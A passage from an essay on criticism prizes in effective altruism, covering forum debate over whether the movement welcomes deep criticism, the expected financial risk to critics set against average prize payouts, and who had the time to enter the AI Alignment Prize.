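The anonymous group claimed that effective altruists welcome shallow criticism and resist deep criticism. Discussing this claim, one forum user said their own criticism had never led to dialogue or had any noticeable effect. They suspected that powerful people only pretended to welcome critics, but admitted that this was hard to know from outside. Another user said that, in their experience, people would happily debate a discounting formula but not a practical complaint or a complaint about a particular person. Someone else objected that the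 movement's leaders had changed their minds about major issues, including whether members should take highly paid jobs to give the money away.

A prize is small compensation for the risks Cremer described. A researcher who earns $70,000 a year and thinks a critique has a 5% chance of putting them out of work for a year faces an expected loss of $3,500. The average entry to the 2022 contest earned about $352, enough to offset only a 0.5% chance. People who publish such critiques anyway must have motives other than money, have less to lose, or write anonymously.

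### Who enters and who stays out

Gavin Leech wrote that the best criticism was never entered, apparently referring to Karnofsky's essay *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). Karnofsky used to believe that critics should focus on the community because the core idea of doing the most good possible was solid, but he had come to think that idea was dangerous if people took it too literally. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, so it would have looked odd for him to collect $20,000 from a panel that included one of its executives.

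A sponsor can easily fix this sort of gap by announcing what an ineligible entry would have won, as ARC did with Karnofsky's ELK proposal. Leech did something similar informally with a list of favourites.

People with demanding jobs are harder to attract. After the AI Alignment Prize had made 16 awards, a commenter who worked on LessWrong looked through the winners and could find none with a full-time project outside AI alignment. They all seemed either to work on alignment already or to have financial support that let them concentrate on it. The commenter hadn't entered because a winning piece seemed likely to take about a month, and they didn't have that much time to spare.

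One of the winners replied that this didn't quite fit his case. He had developed his idea, "whitelisting", in his spare time while taking courses and doing research on the design of molecules. Whitelisting lets an AI make only the kinds of change to the world that are on an approved list. The idea came to him within an hour of reading about the problem, but he spent five to ten hours a week on it over a few months, and also thought about it on walks, in the shower and during boring classes. A second winning piece took about 13 hours, beginning on a long flight. He wasn't working in the field, but he was a student, and few people with a full-time job and a family could have done the same.

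The AI Alignment Prize rewarded research of any kind, so its winners may not be typical of critics. But a critique of a complicated model or plan takes about as much time as that research, and the writer runs the same risk of earning nothing. Contests will tend to attract people who already work in the field or have time to spare. Someone who runs a clinic in Malawi may know what is wrong with a charity's estimate but not have a free month to write it up.

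After reading these replies, one of the prize's organisers decided that the money would probably be better spent on bringing more people in than on rewarding the best work. He thought beginners needed gradual rewards instead of a single high-stakes competition, and suggested something like a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. This is closer to how Critical Care Medicine paid its referees than to how any of the criticism contests paid their critics.
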